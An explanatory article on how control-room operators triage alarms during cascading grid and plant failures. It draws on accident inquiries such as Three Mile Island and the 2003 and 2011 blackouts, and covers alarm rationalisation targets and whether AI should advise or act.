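# Alarm triage in infrastructure control rooms during cascading failures, and which responses to automate

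## How control rooms work and how failures cascade

Alarm triage is the sorting of control-room alarms by how much danger each one indicates and how soon someone must act on it. Power grids, refineries and nuclear plants all depend on it because a few people in one room monitor equipment that may fill a large site or stretch across a country. Triage is hardest during a cascading failure, in which each failure shifts load or stress onto other equipment and causes it to fail in turn. Hundreds of alarms can then arrive within minutes. Most need no action, but operators have less and less time to deal with the rest. Engineers have responded partly by showing operators fewer alarms and partly by automating some responses. How far to take either approach, and whether AI changes the answer, depends first on what operators can see and do, and how long they have to do it.

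### What an operator sees and can do

The operator is the person on shift who watches and steers the system. Nearly everything on the operator's desk comes from a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Instruments in the field send it measurements, such as flows, voltages, temperatures and pressures, and equipment states, such as an open circuit breaker or a stopped pump. A central computer compares these with preset limits and sends the operator's commands to the equipment. Process plants such as refineries have similar systems, in which the computer also adjusts most of the valves from moment to moment. Lundteigen points out in *Control rooms, alarm management, and utility systems* that even a highly automated plant still needs people for regular operation, emergencies and maintenance.

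*Control Room of the Future* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) describes the desks from which the Australian Energy Market Operator runs the grid of eastern and southern Australia. Each desk has seven screens, a small extra display for logged events and a telephone with speed-dial buttons, and larger shared displays hang on the wall. Training exercises there involve 28 software applications, and operators use ten to twelve of them heavily. The two that matter most here are the alarm list, a running table of what has gone wrong and where, and the single-line diagram, a schematic map of the network.

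The researchers fitted two operators with eye-tracking glasses during a day of exercises. In one exercise a line tripped (disconnected automatically), and an operator with five years' experience spent two and a half minutes investigating. The operator used four applications and ten windows, switching between them fourteen times. One person's result on one training day does not establish a norm, but the exercise represented an ordinary day, so it gives some idea of how much work it takes to investigate a single failure when nothing else is pressing.

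Once operators understand the problem, they have a fairly wide choice of remedies. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), from the French grid company RTE, lists the main ones: change how lines connect so that power takes another route, raise or lower generation, cut consumption by a few per cent, or draw on batteries. Operators mostly look for a remedy by hand, from experience, and test it in a simulator before using it. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so a slow remedy may be useless if operators start it an hour late.

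Operators do much of their coordination by telephone. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a standard from the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, requires grid companies to keep their areas reliable by acting themselves or by instructing others, such as power station staff. Operators also call one another for information. PNNL, a US government laboratory, found from interviews about blackouts that much of the information operators asked for could have been on their own displays. They wanted to verify it, and they needed to know what the other control room was doing as well as the state of its equipment.

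### Four layers of response

The operator is one layer among several, and the layers differ above all in speed.

| Layer | Usual time to act | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Fractions of a second | Disconnects equipment when a measurement crosses a limit |
| Automatic control | Seconds | Adjusts generators, voltages or valves to hold them at their intended values |
| Operators | Minutes | Diagnose the problem, switch equipment, change generation, instruct others |
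| Engineers and managers | Hours to months | Find root causes, arrange repairs, revise settings and plans |

The top row follows from the physics of the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, explains that a grid can become unstable within a few cycles of the alternating current, and in North America a cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second. No person can react in that time. One protective relay from Hydro-Québec, the Quebec power company, takes 170 milliseconds, or about ten cycles, to respond to excess voltage or an overloaded line, according to Electricity Forum's *Alstom Grid/Hydro-Québec sign license for new relay technology*. Relays can also shed load, deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system, when the grid's frequency or voltage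 falls too far.

Automatic control makes gentler adjustments. Voltage regulators on generators correct small drifts in voltage, and a central program continually raises or lowers the output of power stations by small amounts so that generation matches demand.

At the operators' layer, NERC has required grid companies to make a "real-time assessment" at least once every 30 minutes. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) stresses that this is a human judgement. It relies on two computer programs. One is a state estimator, which works out the most plausible condition of the whole grid from imperfect measurements. The other performs contingency analysis, which repeatedly examines what would happen if each important line or generator failed next.

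Some alarms need specialists from outside the control room. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for the control room of a particle accelerator, specifies that alarms go to system engineers or physicists when the root cause is outside the operators' responsibility. Grids and process plants need a similar route, since an operator can work around a faulty sensor but seldom has the means to redesign or replace it.

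The fast layers only partly keep the system safe while the slow ones catch up. Most protection guards a particular piece of equipment, using measurements taken nearby. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but shifts the power it was carrying onto other lines.

### How three lines fail

Suppose three identical lines carry a total of 300 MW from a group of power stations to a city. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explains, alternating current divides on its own among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly their opposition to the current, so each line carries 100 MW. Protection equipment disconnects any line that carries more than 140 MW. All three lines are well below that limit, and there are no alarms.

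Lightning now knocks out the first line. The city still draws 300 MW, so the other two lines carry 150 MW each, which is 10 MW over their limit. Protection correctly trips one of them. The last line then carries the full 300 MW, more than twice its limit, so protection correctly trips it too, and the city loses power.

Real lines can carry an overload for a short time. An overloaded conductor heats up, stretches and sags, and it short-circuits when it hangs too close to a tree or another obstacle. Grid companies therefore give most lines a normal rating and a higher emergency rating. An overload of 10 MW might leave minutes for an operator to respond, but an overload of 160 MW would leave far less time. Failures can also spread in other ways. Voltage can collapse, generators can fall out of step with one another, and in the Iberian blackout of 2025 excessive voltage drove the cascade.

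To save the city, operators have to act before the lightning strikes. Grid companies follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to be able to survive the loss of any single line, generator or other important element at all times. In the example, losing one line leaves two to share the total, and neither may carry more than 140 MW, so the three lines together may carry at most 2 × 140 = 280 MW. At 300 MW, the system was already 20 MW over the safe total, although every line was 40 MW below its own limit. An alarm that compares each line with its own limit cannot detect this, so control rooms also need contingency analysis.

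The rule still applies after the first failure. Suppose the operators had kept the flow to 280 MW. After the lightning strike, the two surviving lines would carry exactly 140 MW each, and nothing else would trip. But losing another line would put all 280 MW on the last one. To be secure again, the operators would have to halve the flow to 140 MW by raising generation on the city's side, finding another route or, failing those, shedding load. They would have to do this while alarms from the first failure were still arriving, and the policy in force in 2003 allowed them at most 30 minutes.

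The arithmetic is harder when the lines are not identical. Suppose the third line has twice the impedance of the others, and all three limits are still 140 MW. The power then divides in the ratio 2:2:1. If one of the two better lines fails, the other takes two thirds of the total, so the safe total is 210 MW, rather than the 280 MW for identical lines. On a real network with thousands of lines, nobody can do these sums by eye, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the network model.

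Some grid operators also prepare for two simultaneous losses (N-2), for instance where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could take out both. This costs money every day because the lines carry less power than they could. Every operator therefore limits the combinations of failures it prepares for, and worse ones remain possible.

### Why one fault produces many alarms

The first lightning strike would trigger eight messages to the control room before anything in the city reacted. At each end of the struck line, the relay would report that it had operated and the breaker would report that it had opened. Each of the two surviving lines would report an overload from both ends. If the voltage in the city then sagged, every substation that measures it might report the same sag separately.

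Real installations have many more reporting points than this. Hydro-Québec's regional control centres are estimated to receive up to 150 alarms for a fault in one transformer and up to 2,000 for a fault at a generating station's substation, the first 300 of them within five seconds. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them, commonly defined as more than ten in ten minutes.

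A failed data link makes matters worse because the control room loses contact with every device behind it, and each may generate its own message even if the device is working properly. In *Keeping Up with the Landscape*, Hemmati, Custer and colleagues (2023) studied the alarm records of OG&E, an electricity company in Oklahoma, and attributed some of the largest bursts of alarms to local weather or lost communications.

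A value that hovers around a threshold can set off the same alarm repeatedly. If a line has a limit of 140 MW and successive readings are 139, 141, 139 and 141 MW, it crosses the limit three times, and a simple alarm system records every crossing. At OG&E, voltage-regulating devices that flickered in and out of their alarm condition produced more than a million alarms in January 2023, 92.9 per cent of all those logged that month. Most of a log can therefore come from one unimportant cause. A log can also overstate how many alarms operators saw, because these came and went too fast to appear on their screens.

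Strictly, an alarm is a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from an operator. A message that needs no response is an event, however urgent it looks. The eight messages in the example contain one alarm, or perhaps two, because the surviving lines are over their limits and someone must reduce the flow. The message that a relay worked as intended is an event. It belongs in the record and helps explain the alarm, but it requires no action from the operator in the next few minutes.

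Hemmati and colleagues applied much the same test to two types of recloser, a switch that cuts off a faulty stretch of line and then tries to reconnect it. One type could send 57 different signals and the other 45. Specialists and senior operators reviewed them and found only nine that called for action, some of which allowed a day for it. Messages from the first type jumped from 2,981 in April 2023 to 184,782 in May. The number that met the test was 1,061 in April and 1,057 in May, so the reclosers gave operators no more to do in May than in April.

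### Routine responses, novel events and two kinds of AI

A routine response is an action whose trigger, content and expected effect engineers specified and tested before the event. In the three-line example, a grid company might install a scheme that detects the loss of any one line and immediately cuts generation at the sending end by 20 MW and disconnects 20 MW of customers in the city. Each surviving line then carries 140 MW. With this scheme, the company could run the lines at 300 MW after all, provided that the scheme acts before protection does. Grid companies do use such arrangements, which are called remedial action schemes.

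A novel event is a situation that the procedures, models and automatic schemes were not designed and tested for. Suppose two of the lines fail together, which nobody planned for. The scheme removes its 20 MW, but the last line still carries 280 MW, twice its 140 MW limit. Whether an event is novel depends little on how severe it is. The planning studies may cover a hurricane but not a quiet afternoon when the computer has the wrong impedance for one line, and the screens can look normal in that case.

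An advisory AI informs or recommends but cannot operate equipment, while an acting AI sends commands that reach the equipment without a person approving each one. The same model could serve in either role, depending on what its output connects to. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm dashboard from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that runs an AI model on the premises, as part of a programme to give operators real-time guidance. Used that way, the model is advisory. Marot and colleagues (2020) wanted AI to remain in that role. They argued that only people could reasonably provide the coordination, accountability and explanation that a critical system demands, and they worried that operators who relied on persuasive recommendations would lose their skill.

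That argument cannot rule out all unsupervised action, since relays have acted without approval for decades. A better reason for caution is that engineers can write down in advance what a relay will do at every measurement it might receive, while an AI may work out its response on the spot. Whether that response counts as routine depends on how thoroughly people have tested it in similar conditions, and Choi lists extreme cases missing from an AI's training as one obstacle to using it on the grid.

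Escalation, in which the machine hands a decision to a person with its reason and the evidence instead of acting, may be too slow for some novel events. In the Australian exercise, looking into a single tripped line took two and a half minutes. If two of the three lines fail together, the last may trip long before an operator has finished looking. In that case no person makes the decision, and the outcome depends on whatever protection was already in place.

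## How operators lose track of an emergency: evidence from accidents

Escalating a decision to a person helps only if that person knows what state the system is in. Inquiries into four accidents describe operators who did not know, for different reasons. At Three Mile Island and at the Milford Haven refinery, they had far more alarms than they could use. In Ohio in 2003, the alarms stopped, and operators took about an hour and a half to realise. In the south-western United States in 2011, a computer had calculated the danger 44 minutes ahead, but the operator did not have the result on screen. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another, as a shorter alarm list would not have helped in Ohio, where no alarms were arriving.

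Inquiries tend to count every message that sounds or flashes as an alarm, so their totals include many that are strictly events.

### Too many alarms

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As designed, the reactor shut down within seconds and a relief valve opened to let off excess pressure. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the reactor's coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes.

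More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the controls, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave them no useful information. Meanwhile, a light on the panel indicated that the power used to open the relief valve was off. The operators assumed the valve had closed, but the light showed the command sent to the valve, not its position.

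They also misread the water level. The level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the coolant's pressure, was rising, and they had been trained never to let the system fill up completely. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically started adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute after that, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the tank, so the level kept rising and reassured the operators while the reactor emptied. The Commission pointed out that the instruments showed pressure and temperature, but none showed directly that the two together meant the coolant was turning into steam.

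There were other clues that the relief valve was open. Under one procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the valve was a sign that it was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But a small leak usually kept the pipe at nearly 200°F, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to leftover heat. At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the pit beneath the reactor building, a clear sign of a leak. The loss of water continued until 6:22, when someone closed the backup valve. By then the top of the reactor core was uncovered.

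The Commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a control room that might be adequate for normal running but was seriously deficient in an accident. It accepted that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it did not regard "operator error", the explanation other investigators had given, as the fundamental cause. It also found that people in the industry had foreseen the danger. Thirteen months before the accident, after a similar event at another plant, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had urged the company to send operators clear instructions not to turn off emergency cooling, but no new instructions followed.

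Suppressing alarms would have solved only part of the problem. Even if only the ten most important alarms had sounded, the valve light would still have misled the operators, and their training would still have called for cutting the flow of water.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted operations at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve that should have let liquid out of a processing column was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid backed up and overflowed into the flare system, which is meant to burn off waste gas, where it overfilled a drum and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded in the early afternoon.

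In the last 11 minutes the operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, which is about 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. At that rate, about 62 more alarms would have arrived in the time the Australian operator took to look into a single tripped line. The alarms were also poorly prioritised, so the operators could not easily pick out the few that mattered. An operator can press an acknowledge button every 2.4 seconds, but nobody can read each message, find the equipment and decide what to do at that pace. Prompt acknowledgements in a log are therefore weak evidence that anyone understood the alarms.

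*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's health and safety regulator, HSE, reports that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. But it also lists inadequate maintenance, changes to the plant that nobody had assessed for their consequences, screens without an overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The last of these matters a good deal because the count of 275 alarms covers only the final minutes of an emergency that had been developing for hours, and the best time to shut down was long before then. A clear rule for when to stop the unit might have helped more than reducing the number of alarms.

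A better overview of the plant might also have helped. At both plants, operators were wrong about a valve's position, but its true position had effects that could be measured elsewhere. If liquid enters a column and does not leave, it accumulates, whatever the valve indicator shows. A display comparing flow into and out of the column could have exposed the closed valve at Milford Haven. A better alarm list would not have been a substitute for such a display.

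### Silence taken for normality

FirstEnergy, a grid company in northern Ohio, lost its alarms shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the company's analysis suggested that the alarm program had stalled while processing a single alarm. The program produced nothing more, and new data piled up until they overflowed the available memory. At 14:41 the main server that hosted the program failed. Its software moved automatically to a standby server, as intended, but the stalled program moved with it, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. A standby server is much less help against a faulty program that moves with the other software than against a broken machine.

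| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | They have no warning of it |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring grid company, AEP, calls about a line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | They have no alarm for it and dismiss the report |
| 14:54 | The standby server fails and support staff start work | Nobody tells them |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and trips | They have no alarm |
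| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server and believe that everything works | Nobody asks them whether alarms are arriving |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and trips | They have no alarm |
| 15:36 | MISO, which oversees the region's grid companies, calls about what would happen if the second line failed | MISO does not yet know that the line has already failed |
| 15:41 | A third major line touches a tree and stays out of service | They have no alarm |
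| 15:42 | An operator tells support staff that the alarms are not working | They now know that the alarms have failed |
| 16:05 | Another major line trips, and the failures begin to spread beyond northern Ohio | It is probably too late to stop the cascade |

*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the investigation by the reliability body NERC, notes that support staff were unaware of the stall for at least 40 minutes. Even when the second server failed, they did not realise that the alarms had stopped before the servers failed. The operators took even longer to notice the stall, more than 90 minutes by NERC's account and 88 by the Task Force's times. Scores of routine alarms would have arrived in that period on a typical day, so the silence was abnormal. Another hint was that screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59. Paper charts also kept scrolling while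 their pens drew a flat line, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

Neighbouring grid companies, a nuclear plant, field staff and customers all called the operators about signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the calls because they relied on an outdated picture of the grid. Their doubt was understandable, since the lack of an alarm is a good reason to question a caller who reports a tripped line, provided the alarm system is working. The operators did not know whether theirs was working, and when a system has failed, the absence of an alarm is not evidence either way.

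The rest of FirstEnergy's computer system kept collecting accurate measurements. If the operators had known that the alarms were down, they could have searched the displays by hand. This would have been slow, but NERC thought it would have given them the chance to find the first lost line shortly after 15:05.

An alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but the Task Force found that FirstEnergy's had no such feature. This feature has to check more than whether the software is running. When support staff restarted the server at 15:08, the diagnostics showed every expected process running, yet the alarms were still frozen. A stronger test sends an artificial alarm through the whole chain at regular intervals, and a separate device sounds if the alarm does not reach the operator's desk. Run once a minute, this test would have exposed the stall about 50 minutes before FirstEnergy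 lost its first major line.

Early discovery can also make a fault safer to fix. FirstEnergy and the system's supplier concluded that evening that only a complete restart could have cleared the fault. Staff had discussed one after 15:42 but decided against it, because the grid already looked precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. Restarting at 14:16 would have been much less risky.

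Working alarms would not have prevented the first line from failing. It was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load when it touched a tree, so no overload alarm would have come first. But the operators would have learned of the loss once it happened, 26 minutes before the second line tripped and an hour before the cascade began to spread. NERC rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and traced the blackout to decisions and omissions. These included having no check on the alarm system, having no procedure for telling operators about computer failures, and FirstEnergy's letting trees grow too close to its lines.

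### Warnings that nobody used

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped two steps of a switching procedure while preoccupied with finding help for a later task. The mistake tripped a 500 kV line that carried power towards San Diego. Eleven minutes later San Diego had no electricity, and about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico's Baja California lost power. The N-1 criterion is meant to prevent the loss of a single line from causing a cascade like this. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, the reliability body, jointly concluded that the grid had not been in a secure N-1 state that afternoon (FERC and NERC, 2012).

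Much of the disturbance spread through two transformers in the Coachella Valley that belonged to the Imperial Irrigation District, a grid company with lines between Arizona and San Diego. Forty-four minutes before the Arizona line tripped, the company's contingency analysis had shown that if one transformer failed, the other would rise to about 139 per cent of its normal rating, above the 127 per cent at which protection would disconnect it. The program coloured the result on a page that the operator had not opened, and gave no sound or message to alert him or her. When the line tripped, both transformers went to 130 per cent, and protection disconnected them within 40 seconds.

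After the blackout, the company began working with its supplier to add an audible alarm and told operators to keep the contingency display open at all times. But FERC and NERC say in a footnote that nothing indicated the company would have acted on the result even if the operator had seen it. The same analysis had produced similar warnings on several days that summer, and each time the company had planned to respond after a failure rather than before it. On at least one earlier day, the load was so high that this plan could not have worked if a transformer had failed, but none did.

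If both transformers failed, the company planned to relieve a third by starting gas turbines, but even the fastest took about ten minutes to reach full output. On the day, the third transformer lasted four minutes, and only because somebody had set its protection at 207 per cent of the normal rating instead of the 120 per cent the company intended. Turbines that slow have to be started before the first failure. An alarm on the contingency result would have warned the operators of a danger that the company's plan accepted.

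The result also concerned a different failure from the one that occurred. The company's computer model covered very little of its neighbours' grids, and the company had not identified the link between its transformers and the Arizona line in its studies. A diligent operator could have learned that the margin was small, but not that the failure of a line in another state was about to eliminate it. Reducing the load on the transformers would still have helped in either case.

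Another grid company in the area had lost its contingency analysis altogether more than half an hour before the blackout and told nobody. The regional reliability coordinator, which monitors all the grid companies in the area, could see on its own system that this company was violating limits. The coordinator did not pass the warnings on because it did not know that the company could no longer see them itself.

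The 2003 blackout suggests caution about sounding an alarm for every important contingency result. At about 15:00 on the day of the blackout, according to the Task Force, MISO's contingency analysis listed several hundred violations, some of them on FirstEnergy's grid. An alarm for each one would have flooded operators at about the time FirstEnergy lost its first major line. MISO also received alarms when circuit breakers opened on FirstEnergy's lines, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

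### Holding on to one explanation

The reliability coordinator in 2011 had sorted its alarms into eight categories by importance, and only the top two made a sound. FERC and NERC report that when the Arizona line tripped, so many alarms sounded at once that an operator had difficulty deciding which to follow. Both operators on duty also had to answer the telephone, and one left the desk used for studying possible failures to help the other.

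Meanwhile, the operator noticed that the Coachella Valley transformers had tripped, but he was focused on when the Arizona line would return. The line had tripped before, most recently in July, without causing a cascade. Its owner had promised to restore it within minutes, but could not reconnect it that quickly because the alternating current at the two ends had drifted too far out of step. The coordinator gave no instructions during the 11 minutes.

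Much the same thing happened in the other control rooms. At Three Mile Island, the operators explained away a hot pipe because the pipe always ran hot. At FirstEnergy, an operator dismissed a neighbour's report because his own equipment did not confirm it. Each explanation was reasonable at first, but the operators kept fitting new evidence to it. More alarms might not have changed their minds, because an operator who has settled on an explanation can interpret the next alarm as another consequence of it.

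It is uncertain why the crew at Three Mile Island eventually closed the backup valve, which changed the course of the accident. The reactor supplier's representative recalled asking by telephone whether the valve was closed. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. If either the representative or the supervisor prompted the decision, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours with the original explanation. Closing the valve was also easy to try, and the crew could do it without knowing which explanation was right.

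The evidence on this point is limited. Four people handled the early stages at Three Mile Island, and only two operators were on shift in each of the coordinator's offices in 2011. Their behaviour shows that trained people can hold on to a wrong explanation during a real emergency, but not how often they do so or whether a second person at the desk would usually catch the mistake. We cannot answer these questions from the Australian eye-tracking exercise either, because it simulated an ordinary day.

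### The limits of accident reports

At Three Mile Island, the 4:11 alarm about water beneath the reactor building came after more than 100 others, while several instruments seemed to support a different explanation. The alarm looks decisive to readers today because they know the relief valve was open. To judge whether an alarm was good enough, a designer has to consider what else was sounding at the time and how often the same alarm had sounded when nothing was wrong.

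Investigators also have to guess what people would have done with better information. They can use computer simulations to test guesses about the physical system. For instance, FERC and NERC simulated the 2011 blackout without the accidental loss of a generator in Mexico and found that the blackout would still have happened. But they could not simulate how the operator would have responded to an audible alarm, and their footnote about the company's habits shows how much a phrase like "could have avoided" assumes.

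One FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. If it was written at the time, the operator knew about the loss almost at once and apparently told no one. In that case, the remedy would be a rule about reporting faults, and an automatic test of the alarm system would have added little.

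A more serious difficulty is that inquiries seldom examine alarm floods that operators handled safely. Suppose a refinery has 50 alarm floods as severe as Milford Haven's, and its operators handle 49 safely. An inquiry into the other one will find a very large number of alarms and may well blame them for the accident, even though just as many alarms did no harm 49 times. To know how much the alarms contributed, investigators would have to compare the accident with those 49 floods and with less severe ones.

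Some of that evidence existed before each of these accidents, except perhaps Milford Haven. The reactor supplier knew of an earlier event in which operators had turned off emergency cooling without serious harm. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, though not in the same way. The Imperial Irrigation District had already had a day when its plan could not have worked. None of these events did enough damage to force a change. If a control room keeps the full alarm log of every alarm flood, including those that end without damage, its staff can at least compare the next flood with earlier ones.

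## Measuring the alarm load and removing alarms that need no response

An alarm log from ordinary days shows how many alarms operators receive, how often alarms arrive too fast to handle, and which equipment sends most of them. Staff can use the log to remove many alarms that should not reach the operator.

*Improving Distribution Control Center Situational Awareness*, a project outline from EPRI, a US research organisation for the power industry, lists the steps in order. Staff collect the alarm log and measure how the alarm system performs. They write an alarm philosophy, which defines what counts as an alarm and how to handle it, and they fix the few signals that alarm most often. These steps often overlap. Staff then review every alarm in turn and control later changes so that unnecessary alarms do not return.

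### Counting alarms and finding the worst offenders

FirstEnergy, whose alarms stalled in 2003, later measured the alarm load at one of its switching desks. The desk received 275,565 alarms in 181 days and was in flood 26.3 per cent of the time (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017, *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices*). One device at one substation sent 34,502 alarms, and a single transformer alarm sounded 24,772 times, so these two sources produced about a fifth of the load.

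Sorting the log by source is enough to find problem alarms like these, and software can look for less obvious ones. An Australian project reported by CSIRO, the national science agency, used machine learning to detect rapidly repeating alarms, with good results, but its attempt to find patterns within bursts of alarms was inconclusive.

FirstEnergy's total works out to about 1,520 alarms a day, but Bhatt and colleagues give a daily average of 786. The figures agree if the average excludes messages that a condition has returned to normal, which made up almost half the log. Because a choice like that can halve the reported rate, staff should set the counting rules before measuring a baseline and keep to them afterwards. They should count alarms per operator and include only those that reach the operator's screen.

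### Targets and the evidence for them

Most targets come from three documents written for process plants: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation; IEC 62682, its international counterpart; and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their main figures.

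| Measure | Target | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1, with about 2 as the upper limit | All three |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | All three |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Stale alarms (active for more than about 24 hours) | Under 5 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| | Under 10 | EEMUA 191 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1%, with 5% as the upper limit | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |

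An alarm is standing while its condition lasts, and becomes stale after about a day. Stale alarms clutter the list where operators have to spot new ones. The EEMUA figures predate the guide's fourth edition, which came out in November 2024 (EEMUA, 2024). IChemE Safety Centre warns that other industries may need to adjust the targets. FirstEnergy's desk was in flood 26.3 per cent of the time, so far outside the targets that fine adjustment would make little difference.

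Alarms can overwhelm operators in an emergency even when a control room meets its targets for average rate and flood time. Suppose 100 alarms arrive within ten minutes and another 44 arrive over the rest of the day. The average is exactly one per ten minutes, and the flood takes up only 0.7 per cent of the day. Over a 30-day month, the 1 per cent limit allows about seven hours of flood. A designer concerned with cascading failures should therefore look first at the peak rate.

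The target of one alarm per ten minutes comes from reasoning about what an operator has to do for each alarm. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the operator has to notice the alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, do it, and check that it worked. Operators can generally manage this at that rate, roughly 150 alarms a day, without neglecting their other duties.

The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes has some experimental support. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, tested 39 volunteers on a simulated pipeline and found that their performance dropped severely between ten and twenty alarms in ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that the volunteers were students and that they responded as quickly at ten alarms as at one.

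Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs. According to *Chemical Processing*, the operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm when 15 alarms arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At the higher rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, faster than the operators could handle them, so a queue formed.

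These experiments probably overstate what an operator can handle, because the participants had no other work to do. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an estimate of about 49 seconds per alarm, based on videos of operators dealing with upsets in simulator training. Earlier research suggested that people should be busy for at most 80 per cent of the time available, which raises the estimate to about one minute per alarm (49 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds). Even a minute may be too short for a grid. The Australian operator who spent two and a half minutes on one tripped line would handle only four such alarms in ten minutes.

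### How a backlog builds up

An operator who takes one minute per alarm clears ten alarms in ten minutes. If sixty arrive in that time, fifty are still waiting, and clearing them takes another fifty minutes even if no more arrive. If new alarms keep coming at five per ten minutes, clearing the backlog takes 100 minutes. An operator who takes only 26 seconds per alarm would still have about 37 of the sixty waiting after ten minutes.

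The delay matters because some of the waiting alarms may be urgent. Suppose all sixty arrive together, one needs attention within 15 minutes, and the operator takes them in no particular order. The operator has only a one in four chance of reaching the urgent alarm in time. If staff had already removed half the alarms as unnecessary, the chance would rise to one in two. Ranking the alarms would improve it further.

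### Reviewing each alarm

Engineers call the alarm-by-alarm review rationalisation. For each alarm, a team of operators, engineers and maintenance staff asks what problem it indicates, what the operator should do about it, how long the operator has to act, and what will happen if nobody does. The team also bases the alarm's priority on the answers.

In the three-line example, an overload alarm easily qualifies as an alarm. A line is carrying too much, and the operator should reduce the flow and may have a few minutes to do so before protection trips the line. The reports from the two ends of the line describe the same problem and call for the same response, so one alarm is enough for both. The relay messages require no operator response, so they become events.

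For events that need no operator response, Bhatt and colleagues suggest showing operators status information in a separate window, which helps them follow the state of the grid, and sending messages meant for equipment specialists directly to those specialists. Separating events this way does not require a new control system.

Some alarms have no response only because nobody has worked one out. A careless review could have removed the Imperial Irrigation District's transformer warning of 2011, because the district planned to act only after a failure. Before the team reclassifies an alarm as an event, it should therefore check whether the planned response can work in the time available.

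Companies also disagree about what counts as a timely response. Bhatt and colleagues set the limit at 30 minutes. OG&E, the Oklahoma electricity company, kept some recloser alarms that operators may deal with any time within a day. The 30-minute rule would move those off the alarm list and make them maintenance jobs or status information. The stricter rule seems better for a list that operators must use during a cascade, provided that someone is responsible for the slower work.

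A full review takes a lot of effort. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* reports that Irving Oil, a Canadian refiner, reviewed more than 4,000 tags, the named signals that alarms belong to, in seven weeks. A Kuwaiti refinery described by Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues had more than 200,000 alarm points. Its engineers first had to build a tool to compare the contractors' alarm lists with the control system's settings, because the two did not match. OG&E saved work by reviewing reclosers by type, so one decision about a signal applied to every device of that type.

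The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that existing plants usually begin with the alarms that add most to the load. A full review should follow if the plant still misses its targets, or take place immediately if far too many alarms have a high priority. Staff can estimate the effect of proposed changes by applying them to the previous month's or year's alarm log, but if that period contained no major fault, the estimate will be of little use for predicting the effect on alarm floods.

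### Deadbands and delays

Some alarms pass the review but repeat too often. If the cause is a measurement hovering around the alarm level, the usual remedy is a deadband, a gap between the level at which an alarm starts and the level at which it clears. Suppose an alarm starts at 100 and successive readings are 99, 101, 99, 101, 98, 102 and 96. If it clears as soon as the value drops below 100, the operator receives three alarms. If it clears only below 97, the operator receives one alarm, which still starts at the first reading of 101 and clears at 96.

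If a deadband is too wide, an alarm can stay on after the value has returned within its limit, for example when the value settles at 98. If the value later climbs to 130, no new alarm sounds because the old one never cleared. A second alarm at a higher level can cover this case if that level calls for a different response.

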